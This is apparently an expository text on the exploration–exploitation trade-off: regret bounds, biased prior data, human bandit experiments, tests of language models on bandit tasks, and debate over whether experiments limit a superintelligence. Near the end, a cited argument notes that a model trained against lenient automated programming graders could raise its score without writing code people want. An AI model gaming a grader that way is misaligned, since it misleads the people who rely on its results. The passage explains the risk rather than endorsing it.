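The model reduced the entropy by 0.42 nats, about a fifth. If regret is proportional to the square root of the residual entropy, it should have fallen by a factor of 1.12, but it fell by a factor of 1.85. The bounds, which match only up to constants and a logarithmic factor, therefore greatly underestimated the benefit in this case.

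Changing the accuracy of the blood test shows when further learning helps.

| Error of the blood test | Mechanistic information | Regret, model and learning | Regret, model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.18 nats | 1.99 | 2.80 |
| 0.22 | 0.42 nats | 1.66 | 1.83 |
| 0.02 | 0.63 nats | 1.36 | 1.20 |

With the most accurate test, following the recommendation and ignoring later results worked better. Thompson sampling still occasionally tried other doses, without accounting for how few cycles remained to use what it learned.

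Continued learning was more valuable when the model was biased. When Shufaro and colleagues refitted the model on unrepresentative groups of patients, the regret from following its recommendation rose as high as 3.60, worse than standard dosing, while the combined method's regret never exceeded 1.83. A controller that re-solved the model's equations after every cycle also did worse than standard dosing in the worst case.

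This robustness depends on knowing how often each dose is really the best one after each recommendation, because the combined method uses those frequencies to turn a recommendation into probabilities. The simulation provides them, but no clinical dataset does, because each patient gets only one dose per cycle. The simulation also leaves out cumulative toxicity and changes in a patient's response over time.

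The information can also disappear when the population changes. Shufaro and colleagues construct a case where recommendations stay as good as before for half the possible best doses and become random for the others, which at least halves the mechanistic information. Data from the original population don't reveal this loss. Language models can lose information the same way, and irrelevant changes, such as new labels for the actions, can also cause errors. Shufaro and colleagues prefer physical models because researchers can re-estimate their errors in a new population, but acknowledge that a physical model may also omit what matters for a particular patient.

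### Being confidently wrong

Shufaro and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the regret an agent incurs while overcoming a wrong prior. Suppose a doctor is 80% sure that one of eight doses is the best and divides the other 20% equally among the rest. In fact, her favourite hits the target in 40% of cycles and the best dose in 60%, a gap of 0.2. Before she can identify the best dose with 99% confidence, her expected regret is at least about 6.0. That equals 30 cycles on a dose with this gap, more than the 12 cycles of treatment in their example. The proof assumes that if the doctor thinks one dose is more likely than another to be the best, she is always at least as likely to choose it.

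In the formula behind the bound, about two thirds of this cost comes from requiring 99% confidence rather than from the wrong prior. Substituting other values for her initial confidence shows this.

| Initial confidence in the wrong dose | Minimum regret | Equivalent cycles with a gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5%, the same as for every other dose | 4.0 | 20 |
| 80% | 6.0 | 30 |
| 99% | 8.0 | 40 |
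| 99.99% | 10.8 | 54 |

If she accepts 90% confidence at the end, the figure in the second row falls to about 15 cycles. The number of cycles rises only with the logarithm of the odds she gives her favourite, because every cycle on either of the two doses lowers those odds by a constant factor on average. Overconfidence therefore adds a moderate, one-off delay if the agent gives the truth some probability and its own actions provide evidence. The dogmatic priors of the previous section are much worse because the agent's chosen actions provide no evidence against them.

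### How small errors build up

A model can also be slightly wrong everywhere. Suppose an agent plans 100 steps ahead, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and for every state and action the model assigns at most 0.001 of the probability to the wrong next states. At each step there is then at most one chance in 1,000 that the real outcome departs from the model's. If this happens at step $h$, the prediction can be wrong about the rewards of all $100-h$ remaining steps. The error in the predicted total for any plan is therefore at most

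$$\sum_{h=1}^{100}0.001\,(100-h)=4.95$$

A planner picks the plan with the highest predicted total. It may overestimate that plan by 4.95 and underestimate the best one by 4.95, so it can lose up to 9.9 of a possible 100.

The loss can come close to this limit. Suppose each patient's treatment lasts 100 weeks and each healthy week counts as 1. Plan 1 has a 0.2% weekly risk of permanent relapse, and plan 2 has none. The model gives both a risk of about 0.1% and predicts about 95.2 healthy weeks for each, with plan 1 very slightly ahead. The doctor therefore chooses plan 1, which averages 90.7 healthy weeks, while plan 2 would give 100.

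The maximum loss grows with the square of the number of steps, so a model that is excellent for short plans may provide no useful guarantee for long ones. With the same error per step, the maximum loss is 0.09 out of a possible 10 over ten steps, and 999 out of a possible 1,000 over a thousand steps.

If the doctor never updates the model, she loses 9.3 weeks per patient, or 9,300 weeks over a thousand patients. If she keeps learning, she will see that about 18% of patients on plan 1 relapse, when the model predicted less than 10%. After about 86 patients, she will typically have 20-to-1 evidence that the prediction is wrong. Once her estimate for plan 1 falls below the 95.2 weeks predicted for plan 2, she switches.

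Unless she explores, she won't notice an error that makes the better plan look worse. Suppose the model correctly gives plan 1 a weekly risk of 0.08%, but still gives plan 2 a risk of 0.1% when the true risk is zero. She chooses plan 1, and her patients average 96.1 healthy weeks, as the model predicted. Every prediction she checks is correct, but her patients lose an average of 3.9 healthy weeks each for as long as she follows plan 1.

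### Old data from a different place

Many agents start with records of past results instead of an explicit model. If old and new results follow the same distributions, each recorded result from a worse arm replaces one new pull of that arm. With enough records, the agent needs no further exploration.

Cheung and Lyu (2024) prove in *Leveraging (Biased) Information* that no policy can both benefit from old data when they are accurate and do no worse than ordinary UCB when they aren't, unless it has a bound on how much the old and new averages differ.

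In both of the hospitals from earlier, B cures 60% of patients, but A cures 50% in the first and 70% in the second. A doctor has a huge set of records from elsewhere in which A cured 50%. The records are identical whichever hospital she works in, so she can't tell from them whether they apply to hers. Suppose she trusts them enough that in the first hospital she would give A to only ten patients in a million on average. Her expected loss there is one cure, compared with the 68 given by the Lai–Robbins formula. But ten patients provide only about 0.87 nats of evidence for distinguishing the two hospitals. If she is in the second, she therefore has at least about a 42% chance of giving B to more than half of her patients, and her expected loss is at least about 21,000 cures.

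In Cheung and Lyu's theorem, the gap in the first world is $T^{-\beta}$, for any β between 0 and 1/2. If a policy uses the old data to improve on UCB's regret there by some power of T, its regret in a suitable second world is at least of order $T^{1-\beta}$, which is more than $\sqrt T$. This is true however much old data the policy has.

Given a bound on the bias, Cheung and Lyu's MIN-UCB policy avoids the dilemma. It calculates two upper confidence bounds for each arm and uses the lower one. The first uses only new results, while the second pools old and new results and adds an allowance for the largest possible bias, weighted by the share of old data.

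If the doctor knows that A's cure rate differs between hospitals by at most five points, A can't cure more than about 55% of her patients, and she can rule it out almost at once. If the difference could be 15 points, A might cure 65%, and she has to test it herself. The limit on the difference has to come from outside the trial, such as from a comparison of many hospitals, because the theorem also rules out learning it during the trial without giving up the protection.

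### Using old prices

Zhang, Zhu and Xie (2025), in *Contextual Online Pricing with (Biased) Offline Data*, prove a similar impossibility result for a seller with old sales data. In their model, demand is a linear function of price and of known features of the product, with $d$ unknown weights. If the weights have changed by at most V since the seller collected the data, the best worst-case regret over T sales periods is of order

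$$\min\Big\{d\sqrt T,\ \ V^2T+\frac{dT}{\lambda}\Big\}$$

up to logarithms, where λ measures how much varied old data there is. The first term is the regret of a seller who ignores the old data. The bias enters as $V^2$ because an error of order V in the weights leads to a similar error in the price, and revenue is nearly flat around the best price.

With ten weights, a million periods, V = 0.01 and λ = 1,000,000, the old data reduce the regret from about 10,000 to 110, ignoring constants. But the bias term grows in proportion to T, so after about ten billion periods the seller would do better to rely on new data alone.

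Zhang and colleagues also give a method for sellers who don't know V. The seller picks a number α between 0 and 1/2. Regret is then at most of order $T^{1-\alpha}$ whatever the bias, and at most of order $T^\alpha$ if the bias is small enough. With α = 1/3 and a million periods, these bounds are 10,000 and 100, compared with 1,000 for the usual $\sqrt T$, leaving out the factor for the number of weights. A seller who expects the old data to be accurate can therefore choose a method with a stronger guarantee if they are and a weaker one if they aren't. The two bounds multiply to T, as in the earlier trade-off between fixed and changing environments.

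Old data can be especially useful when past prices were far from the best one. Suppose demand depends on price alone and hasn't changed. A long record at one price fixes one point on the demand line accurately. Every sale near the best price helps to fix a second point, and two points determine the line, so the seller learns while charging a price close to optimal. If there are at least as many old sales as new periods, and the old price was off by δ, regret is only of order $1/\delta^2$, apart from logarithms. If the old price was almost right, the two points are too close together to determine the slope, but the seller loses little by keeping the old price.

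### When varied cases do the exploring

Differences between cases can also give an agent information that it would otherwise have to explore to get. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2021), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, study a *greedy* agent, which sees a description of each case and always picks the action with the highest estimated reward. If there are two actions, rewards are linear in the description and the cases vary enough, this agent achieves the best possible rate of regret without deliberate exploration.

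Suppose one of two drugs works better for patients with above-average levels of a blood marker and the other for patients with below-average levels, but the doctor doesn't know which is which. Whatever she believes, she gives one drug to patients with high levels and the other to patients with low levels. She therefore keeps getting results for both drugs, and they will show if she has the drugs the wrong way round.

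The cases must be varied enough that, whatever the agent currently believes, each action looks best for some of them, and those cases still cover every relevant characteristic. This condition fails if one drug could be better for everyone. A run of bad luck might then convince the doctor that a drug is worse for all her patients, and she would never use it again. Bastani and her colleagues therefore also propose an algorithm that starts out greedy and explores only if the data suggest that the greedy policy is failing.

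An agent can also do without deliberate exploration if good actions are plentiful. *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) considers many arms whose success rates come from a prior with enough probability near 1. For example, among 1,000 treatments with uniformly distributed cure rates, about ten cure more than 99% of patients. A greedy doctor may drop one of these after an unlucky failure, but others are almost as good. With $m$ treatments and $T$ patients, her Bayesian regret is of order $m+T/m$, up to logarithmic factors. The first term comes from trying every treatment once, and the second from the gap between the best treatments' cure rates and 100%. For a million patients and 1,000 treatments, each term is 1,000.

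Overman and Bayati prove the same rate for a policy that chooses arms at random but increasingly favors those with high average rewards. With only a few arms, this policy can have regret proportional to T. They see an analogy with training a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. If the model already produces correct answers reasonably often, training can simply make those answers more likely. They stress that their theorem covers only bandits. In their simulations, agents with a separate prior for each arm didn't have to try every arm first. With many arms, these agents had lower regret than Thompson sampling, even when the priors were noisy.

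### Simulators that show where to look

A simulator that is wrong about the best plan can still eliminate most of the exploration. Suppose a robot has to make 20 correct turns, left or right, to reach a room with ten doors. One door hides a reward, and the robot gets no other feedback. If it chooses its turns and the door at random, it needs about ten million attempts on average. Its simulator has the right route but puts the reward behind the wrong door. If the robot always follows the simulator's best plan, it never finds the reward. If it uses the simulator only to reach the room and then tries the doors one by one, it needs at most ten attempts.

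This also works if the route is slightly wrong. If exactly one turn is wrong, there are 20 possible corrections, so the robot needs at most 200 attempts. If five turns are wrong, there are 15,504 possible corrections, so it needs at most about 155,000 attempts, still far fewer than ten million. To benefit, the robot must use the simulator's plan as the starting point for a search and have some idea which parts of the simulator could be wrong.

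## How people and language models explore

Psychologists study exploration by giving people bandit problems with small payoffs, and researchers now give similar problems to language models. Experimenters usually compare the participants' choices with the Bayes-optimal policy for the task. Comparing them with the oracle would be unfair, because no participant knows the average payoffs in advance.

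The Bayes-optimal policy depends on a prior, and a participant may not share the experimenter's. In an earlier example, one arm always paid 0.5 and an unknown arm had a 30% chance of always paying 1. Testing the unknown arm was worthwhile with three or more rounds left. A participant who thinks the chance is only 10% should test it only with more than nine rounds left. If she doesn't test it in a five-round game, the experimenter will conclude that she explores too little, although her choice is optimal given her belief.

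Early experiments found that people respond to the value of information, but imprecisely. In 1995 Robert Meyer and Yong Shi reported that people tested promising options less than the optimal policy would and unpromising ones more. In 1997 Jeffrey Banks, Mark Olson and David Porter compared behaviour on two problems, one where the best policy always takes the highest expected immediate reward and one where it has to give up some immediate reward for information. Behaviour differed between the two in the direction theory predicts.

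Mark Steyvers, Michael Lee and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers published a much larger study in 2009, with 451 participants. They compared each person's choices with simple rules, such as staying after a success and switching after a failure, and with an optimal policy that allowed for the person's own assumptions about typical reward rates. People differed clearly in how they chose, and some of these differences correlated with measures of general intelligence. An average over participants can therefore be misleading, because it may look optimal when half of them explore too much and half too little.

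### Two ways to explore

A person may pick an option with a poor record because she wants to learn more about it, which psychologists call *directed exploration*. She may also pick it because her choices are partly random. This is *random exploration*, and it can provide useful information even if she isn't looking for any. A common model of choice includes both:

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{(\hat\mu_a+b\,s_a)/\tau}}{\sum_{a'}e^{(\hat\mu_{a'}+b\,s_{a'})/\tau}}$$

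Here $\hat\mu_a$ is her estimate of arm $a$'s average reward and $s_a$ is her uncertainty about it. The number $b$ sets the size of the bonus for uncertain arms, as in the UCB rule, and τ sets the amount of randomness. With $b=0$, this is the *softmax* rule, under which she chooses almost evenly between arms with similar estimated rewards but almost always picks an arm whose estimate is much higher than the rest.

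In *Cortical substrates for exploratory decisions in humans*, Daw, O'Doherty and colleagues (2006) fitted such models to the choices of 14 people playing four slot machines whose average payoffs drifted from trial to trial. In interviews, 11 of the 14 said they occasionally tried the different machines to find out which was currently best. Softmax fitted their choices much better than a rule that usually takes the best-looking machine and sometimes picks completely at random. Adding a bonus for uncertainty didn't improve the fit, and the best estimate of the bonus was close to zero.

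Daw and colleagues classified 1,515 decisions, about 36%, as exploratory because the person picked a machine that didn't have the highest estimated payoff. The estimates came from the fitted model, so someone who remembered the payoffs differently would also count as exploring.

An uncertainty bonus is hard to detect in an ordinary bandit problem. People mostly choose options that have paid well, so the options they know least about are usually the ones that looked bad. People also tend to repeat their last choice, which keeps them on familiar options. This habit can hide a preference for uncertain options if the model fitted to their choices leaves it out. *Dopaminergic modulation of the exploration/exploitation trade-off in human decision-making* tested 31 men on another drifting four-armed bandit. The model that best explained their choices included this habit, directed exploration and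 random exploration.

### The Horizon Task

In *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma*, Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014) measured the two kinds of exploration separately. In their Horizon Task, a participant plays many short games with two slot machines. The experimenter dictates the first four choices in each game, and the participant then has either one free choice or six.

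*Differential Effects of Psychotic Illness on Directed and Random Exploration* describes a version in which one machine pays an average of 40 or 60 points and the other machine's average is 4 to 30 points higher or lower. Each machine's payouts have a standard deviation of 8 points. Players are told that one machine is always better and that the averages stay constant within a game.

The dictated choices control what the participant knows. In half of the games, she sees one payout from one machine and three from the other, so her estimates of their average payouts have standard errors of 8 and 4.6 points. She then learns more by choosing the machine she has seen once. In the other half, she sees two payouts from each machine, so both choices are equally informative.

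With only one free choice, information is worthless, because she can't use it afterwards. With six, what she learns from the first can improve the other five. The experimenter therefore compares her first free choice in short and long games:

- With unequal information, directed exploration is the increase in how often she picks the machine she has seen once.
- With equal information, random exploration is the increase in how often she picks the machine with the lower average so far.

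The choice model shows why both conditions are needed. Suppose τ, the randomness in a person's choices, is 8 points in short games, and that in long games the person either adds a 6-point bonus for the less familiar machine or doubles τ.

| Record of the less familiar machine | Chosen in short games | In long games, with a bonus | In long games, with more randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points worse | 22% | 38% | 35% |
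| 10 points better | 78% | 88% | 65% |

If the less familiar machine has the worse record, an information bonus and randomness both make the participant choose it more often, so the two kinds of exploration are hard to tell apart. If it has the better record, the bonus still makes the participant choose it more often, but randomness makes them choose it less often. When the participant has equal information about both machines, neither gets a bonus, so only randomness can make the participant choose the one with the worse record more often.

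Wilson and colleagues found that people both sought more information and chose more randomly in long games than in short ones. A general dislike of unfamiliar options can't explain this, because it would affect short games too. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* notes that the short games also control for how variable each person's choices usually are. The difference between short and long games shows that people take the future into account, but not that they explore the right amount.

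Other experiments suggest that directed and random exploration rely on partly separate processes. Daw and colleagues had seen more activity in the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, during exploratory choices. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration* reported that magnetic stimulation of this region during the Horizon Task affected only directed exploration. The drug L-dopa, which the body converts into dopamine, also reduced directed exploration in the study of 31 men.

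Directed exploration gives up reward now for reward later, so it should depend on how much a person values the future. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* found such a link. *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism for reduced random exploration in older adults* reports that older adults use less random exploration. Wilson, Bonawitz and colleagues report in a review that many organisms use both strategies.

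### Randomness that depends on uncertainty

Random exploration may also respond to uncertainty. Under Thompson sampling, an agent chooses more randomly when it is less sure of the rewards. Suppose a person's estimates for two options differ by 10 points. If the standard deviation of her belief about each option is 5 points, Thompson sampling picks the apparently worse option 8% of the time. If it is 10 points, Thompson sampling picks that option 24% of the time. An uncertainty bonus would not affect the choice in either case, because it would be the same for both options.

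In 2018 Samuel Gershman used this difference to test for both strategies in two-armed bandits. He found that people lean towards the option they are less sure about, as under UCB, and that their choices become more random as their total uncertainty rises, as under Thompson sampling. *Trait somatic anxiety is associated with reduced directed exploration*, by Fan, Gershman and Phelps, later reported both effects in two studies with 985 people in total, along with some randomness that didn't depend on uncertainty. People prone to physical symptoms of anxiety showed less directed exploration. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality and psychiatric assessments* (2025) measured exploration across several bandit tasks and found no such links, so the connection with anxiety may depend on the task or on how researchers measure exploration.

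### When apparent mistakes make sense

A participant who explores too much by the experimenter's standard may expect the environment to change. Suppose she thinks each arm has a 10% chance per round of getting a new success rate. After ten rounds, there is only a 35% chance that an arm's rate has stayed the same, so she should keep retesting arms that did badly. If the rates are fixed, she will seem to test unpromising options too much, as Meyer and Shi's participants did.

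In 2013, Shunan Zhang and Angela Yu tested a model in which people discount old results and plan as if the next choice were their last chance to learn. It predicted people's choices in a bandit task better than optimal Bayesian learning and several simple rules did.

The good fit doesn't show why old results lose their influence, since forgetting them has much the same effect as believing they are out of date. An experimenter can separate the two explanations by leaving all past results on the screen, which helps participants who forget but doesn't alter a belief that the averages change. Telling participants that the averages are fixed, as in the Horizon Task, should correct that belief without helping their memory. People still explore more in the long games of that task than in the short ones, so expecting change can't be their only reason to explore.

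Finding the optimal policy also takes an enormous amount of calculation, even with two arms. Adding some randomness to choices takes almost none, and *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* (2026) notes that it can perform almost optimally if the amount of randomness is right. It may therefore be sensible for a person to think less and lose a little reward.

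People may sometimes avoid uncertain options because exploring them takes mental effort, a hypothesis that *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* bases on the limits of human memory and processing. If so, people should avoid uncertainty more when the choice is harder to think through. An unusual prior about the rewards would not by itself produce that pattern, so experiments can distinguish the two explanations by varying the mental effort while keeping the rewards the same.

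### Ordering dinner

Outside the laboratory, people choose among thousands of options and know a lot about them in advance. In 2019 Eric Schulz and his co-authors analysed about 1.6 million orders by 195,333 customers of an online food delivery service. Among restaurants with similar expected quality, customers seemed to favour those whose quality was more uncertain. They also seemed to use what they had learned about some restaurants to judge similar ones.

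The study thus found signs of directed exploration among people spending their own money on dinner. Nobody can calculate the optimal policy for these customers, because it depends on their tastes and on how much they enjoy variety for its own sake, so the data can't show whether they explore too much or too little.

### Early tests of language models

A language model can play a bandit game through text. The prompt describes the options and lists past results, and the model names its next choice. Its weights stay fixed during the game, so it can learn only from what is in the prompt.

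*Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) found that models of that time rarely explored well. Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026) report in *DORA Explorer* that only one of the earlier paper's 32 prompt designs produced robust exploration. That design used GPT-4, asked it to reason step by step, and gave it a summary of past results that a separate program had calculated.

Small changes in prompt wording also affected how models explored. Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration with Foundation Models*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Gemini 1.5 with two prompts. Both prompts told the model to maximise reward, one by pulling the best arm and the other by finding out which arm is best. With the first, models often settled early on a worse arm. With the second, GPT-4 did about as well as UCB and Thompson sampling when two arms differed by at least 40 percentage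 points, but it struggled when they differed by 20.

More random output might make a model explore more. Developers control this randomness with the *temperature*. At a temperature of zero, the model always produces its most likely next word. Gurjar and colleagues tested Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model, over 500 rounds in which each pull of a worse arm added 0.2 to the regret.

| Method | Regret | Runs that never chose the best arm in the second half |
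|---|---|---|
| Llama, temperature 0 | 90 | 90% |
| Llama, temperature 1 | 87 | 85% |
| Llama, temperature 1.5 | 35 | 0% |
| Llama with DORA | 29 | 0% |
| Always the best average so far | 49 | 47% |
| Thompson sampling | 26 | 0% |
| UCB | 18 | 1% |

At temperature 0, the figures fit a model that picked one arm at the start of each run, never switched, and happened to be right in two of 20 runs. A temperature of 1.5 helped, but it also led to more invalid answers and kept the model from settling on the best arm. DORA, the paper's own method, makes the choice of action random without making every word random. It asks the model for several different actions, scores them by how probable the model finds them, and picks among them more and more greedily as the game goes on.

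### People and models on the same task

A model that does badly in a bandit may be poor at choosing what to test, or it may draw the wrong conclusions from its results. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, designed a task that separates the two. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show red half the time. The player makes between 2 and 15 tests and then names the biased button. In each round, up to three buttons are unavailable. Only the final answer counts, so a test never loses reward.

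Each button starts with a 25% chance of being the biased one. One red result raises that button's chance to 37.5%, and three in a row raise it to 66%. If a green result follows the first red, the chance falls to 11%. In this task, the best policy always tests the available button that is currently most likely to be biased, so directed exploration of less familiar buttons has no benefit.

The optimal policy identifies the right button in 67.8% of games. The 46 people who completed the experiment played 100 games each and were right about 61% of the time. Since guessing is right 25% of the time, people achieved about 84% of the optimal policy's improvement over chance. The best language models, such as GPT-5 mini, did about as well as people.

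Guiomar and colleagues separated losses due to poor testing from losses due to poor conclusions. They calculated the score each player would have got with the same tests but perfect reasoning about the results. The loss from poor testing is the optimal policy's score minus this score, and the loss from poor conclusions is this score minus the player's actual score. Several models drew conclusions at least as well as people did, but every model lost more than people did from poor testing, and the difference was statistically significant for all but one of the model settings.

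Longer reasoning before each answer mainly improved conclusions. Among eight models that Guiomar and colleagues tested with both little and much reasoning, the loss from poor conclusions fell by 10.9 percentage points on average and the loss from poor testing by 3.0. One of the models, gpt-oss-20b, wrote about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens (words or parts of words) when choosing tests and 2,000 to 5,000 when giving its final answer, so the smaller gain in testing wasn't because the models thought less about their tests.

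Without long reasoning, GPT-5 chose its tests almost regardless of the evidence. The button it tested had only about a 25% chance of being the biased one, even late in the game. With long reasoning, that chance reached 61% after 15 rounds.

The models sometimes broke the rules by picking unavailable buttons, which the human players' screen didn't allow, and this may explain some of their loss from poor testing. When Guiomar and colleagues left out games with such errors, longer reasoning still improved the models' conclusions more than it improved their testing. Models more capable than GPT-5 have since come out and may choose their tests better.

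### Models that rarely look back

Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, tested DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 in games of 100 rounds, with 200 games per condition. In each round, the model chose to visit planet X or planet Y and either found gold or didn't.

People in an earlier experiment split their choices almost evenly when both planets had gold 25% of the time. At the least random setting, the models chose one planet at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of games. DeepSeek and Gemini switched planets after only about 3% of failures. Sticking with one planet did not reduce the models' reward, since the planets were equally good, but it would have prevented them from detecting a difference if one had been better.

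When X had gold 75% of the time and Y 25%, the models found gold in about 73 to 74 rounds at their better settings, compared with 75 for the oracle, so their regret was about one or two. The Lai–Robbins formula gives about four for this problem, so the models explored less than a consistent policy eventually must. They did well because they almost always tried X first and X was the better planet, just as the doctor who always gives treatment B does well in the hospital where B is best.

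The models also had to answer with a single letter, without any reasoning. Reasoning helped a lot in the experiment by Guiomar and colleagues, so the same models might be less rigid if they could reason before choosing. Raising the temperature didn't solve the problem. At the highest setting, Gemini found gold only about 50 times, partly because some of its answers were invalid.

### Training that rewards greed

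Training on bandit problems lowers regret, but it can also lead a model to abandon good arms. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of two small models, Qwen 2.5 3B and 7B. Some versions learned from worked examples of UCB calculations. Others learned by trial and error, with a reward either for choosing good arms or for making the same choice as UCB.

The table shows results for the 7B model in 64 games of 300 rounds with five arms.

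| Agent | Average reward | Games with the best arm abandoned by round 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.79 | 0% |
| Trained on worked UCB examples | 1.05 | 6.2% |
| Rewarded for matching UCB | 1.05 | 9.4% |
| UCB | 1.04 | 4.7% |
| Thompson sampling | 1.00 | 0% |
| Always the best average so far | 1.01 | 25.0% |

In 64 games, the difference between 9.4% and 4.7% is only three games, so the comparison with UCB is uncertain. But the reasoning that the model wrote out points the same way. In 98% of cases, the model rewarded for matching UCB mentioned a formula with $\ln(N_a+1)$ where UCB has $\ln t$:

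$$\text{average reward of arm } a+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N_a+1)}{N_a}}$$

Under UCB with $C=0.5$, the bonus for an arm pulled only once keeps growing and reaches 1.19 by round 300. In the model's formula, the bonus stays at 0.42 until the model pulls the arm again. If an arm's only result was 0.8 below the leading arm's average, UCB would pull it again, but the model's formula would not lead to another pull unless the leading arm's average fell.

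Chen and colleagues attribute the change to the reward for imitating UCB. Late in a game, UCB mostly picks the arm with the best average, so a model can usually match it by doing the same. Matching UCB in the few rounds when it explores adds little to the reward. The resulting policy does well on average but occasionally loses heavily, like the bandit algorithms that Fan and Glynn call fragile.

### The names of the arms

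A bandit algorithm distinguishes its arms only by their results, but a language model also reads their names. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave models three arms that paid 75, 50 and 25 on average. The names were random strings in some games and words that suggest a ranking, such as "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", in others. The ranking words were either accurate or swapped between the best and worst arms.

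The table gives regret in games with noiseless rewards, as a share of what an agent would lose by always choosing the worst arm.

| Agent | Random strings | Accurate ranking | Misleading ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| UCB1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Without noise, trying each arm once is enough to find the best. With random names, Qwen and Gemini did about as well as UCB1. With misleading names, Qwen and OLMo mostly stayed with the arm called "Highest", although it gave the lowest reward. The misleading names affected Gemini less, but its regret rose to 0.56 in a task where it recommended clothes and the names drew on general knowledge. Each figure for a language model is an average over only ten games, so small differences mean little.

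Austin and colleagues count any influence of the names as a departure from reward-driven choice. But outside experiments, names are often informative, and an agent that trusts them can avoid a lot of exploration. Qwen gained 0.16 from accurate names and lost 0.63 from misleading ones, so trusting the names would help on average only if they were accurate at least about four times in five.

The models explored substantially more and relied less on the names when the rewards were negative (−25, −50 and −75), even though the gaps between the arms were the same as before. Apparently, the models found a reward of 25 good enough to stay with an arm, but tried another after a negative reward.

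## How much trial and error a more capable agent must pay for

People and current language models lose reward that a better explorer would keep. A more capable agent could avoid some of that loss, but it could not get below the lower bounds. Several writers conclude that the need for experiments will hold back any intelligence, however capable. Laid out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. The data an agent holds leave open some facts that matter to its choices.
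2. The agent can learn those facts only by acting.
3. Lower bounds on regret hold whatever the agent computes.
4. The agent must therefore pay for exploration.
5. The price is high enough to slow the agent materially.

The last step doesn't follow from the other four. With both six-digit locks described earlier, the silent one and the one that clicks after each correct digit, the agent's data don't contain the code, only trying codes reveals it, and no computation can replace the tries. But the silent lock takes 500,000 tries on average, and the clicking lock takes at most 60. At one try per second, the silent lock takes about six days on average and the clicking lock at most a minute. At one try per day, they take about 1,370 years and at most two months. The first four steps are true in all of these cases, so they don't determine how long the delay is.

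"Materially" also needs a standard of comparison. An agent that thinks almost instantly might spend nearly all its time waiting for experiments and still finish ten times sooner than a team of human scientists.

### What the available data can settle

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, thinks very little data can support a great deal of inference. In his story "That Alien Message" (2008), he claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would hypothesize general relativity by the third frame. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* replies that any set of data supports only a limited amount of inference. If someone tells you that the first of her three siblings is male and the second female, no intelligence can work out the sex of the third.

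The KL divergence makes this objection precise for the apple. Newton's and Einstein's predictions for an apple falling on Earth differ by about one part in a billion, far less than a pixel, so the frames provide almost no evidence for one theory over the other. Yudkowsky's claim could still be true as he worded it, since an agent can think of a hypothesis without evidence that favours it. But to choose between the theories, the agent needs data on which they disagree.

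In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, sees modern particle physics in the same position. Physicists have many theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. He doubts that a superintelligence would do much better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

Some of Amodei's critics answer that the known laws of physics fit on a postcard. They think we need experiments to find the laws, but that after that experiments mainly save computation. This is true of some experiments. Given a complete description of a new drug and a patient's body, a large enough computer could in principle predict whether the drug would kill the patient. No real computer can do this, so a doctor runs a test instead, but a better method of prediction could make the test unnecessary.

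Other facts don't follow from the laws at all. The laws describe how things change but not how they started, so nobody could derive from them what a dog is, or what dose a particular patient received yesterday. The critics accept that a superintelligence would have to collect some data, but doubt that it would need anywhere near as many experiments as people do. The regret bounds alone can't settle that, because the answer depends on how much uncertainty the agent's knowledge leaves. In the chemotherapy simulation described earlier, a simple model of the drug removed only a fifth of the entropy but nearly half of the regret.

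### Whether the agent has to act

An agent can skip a trial if someone else has already run it and recorded the result. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that for most tasks no such records exist. The text that language models learn from contains plenty of advice about negotiating or running a company, but few step-by-step records of people doing either. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Programming is an exception, because the text is the work itself. He adds that a more efficient learner wouldn't help, because it still couldn't learn from data that don't exist.

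Some evidence suggests that knowing about a task is different from being able to do it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cites a 2025 study of AI agents in laboratories, which found that agents that answered questions about a field well were not reliably competent at laboratory work.

An agent can also practice in simulation instead of the real world. *Limits to Learning* describes the greatest success of this approach, the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which played against itself and within days surpassed what people had learned over centuries. It could generate unlimited data because the rules of Go are completely known, so a simulated game is as good as a real one. For most other tasks, the simulator is only a model and may be wrong.

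Reed thinks an AI company also couldn't tell whether simulated practice was working. He cites evidence that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automated graders accept on SWE-bench, a widely used programming test. A model trained against such a grader could improve its score without writing more code that people want. Some relevant facts also don't exist in advance. Whether customers will buy a product at a given price depends on preferences they reveal only when someone offers it to them.

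Reed doubts that an AI developed in isolation could learn these things quickly once it gets out, because its developers would need a varied set of real problems to find out which learning methods work. He therefore thinks superintelligence is possible but requires wide deployment first. He calls part of this a guess, and much of his evidence concerns how unevenly today's models perform.

Even if an agent has to act to learn, it may not have to act much. Learning efficiency matters as soon as there is any data. If one agent needs 1,000 negotiations to become good and another needs ten, the second needs a hundredth as much trial and error. Deployment can also provide experience quickly. A model that handles a million conversations a day has as many in one day as a person who has ten a day would have in 274 years. The company learns from them only if it finds out how they turned out, and Reed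 notes that customers have to be willing to share that information.

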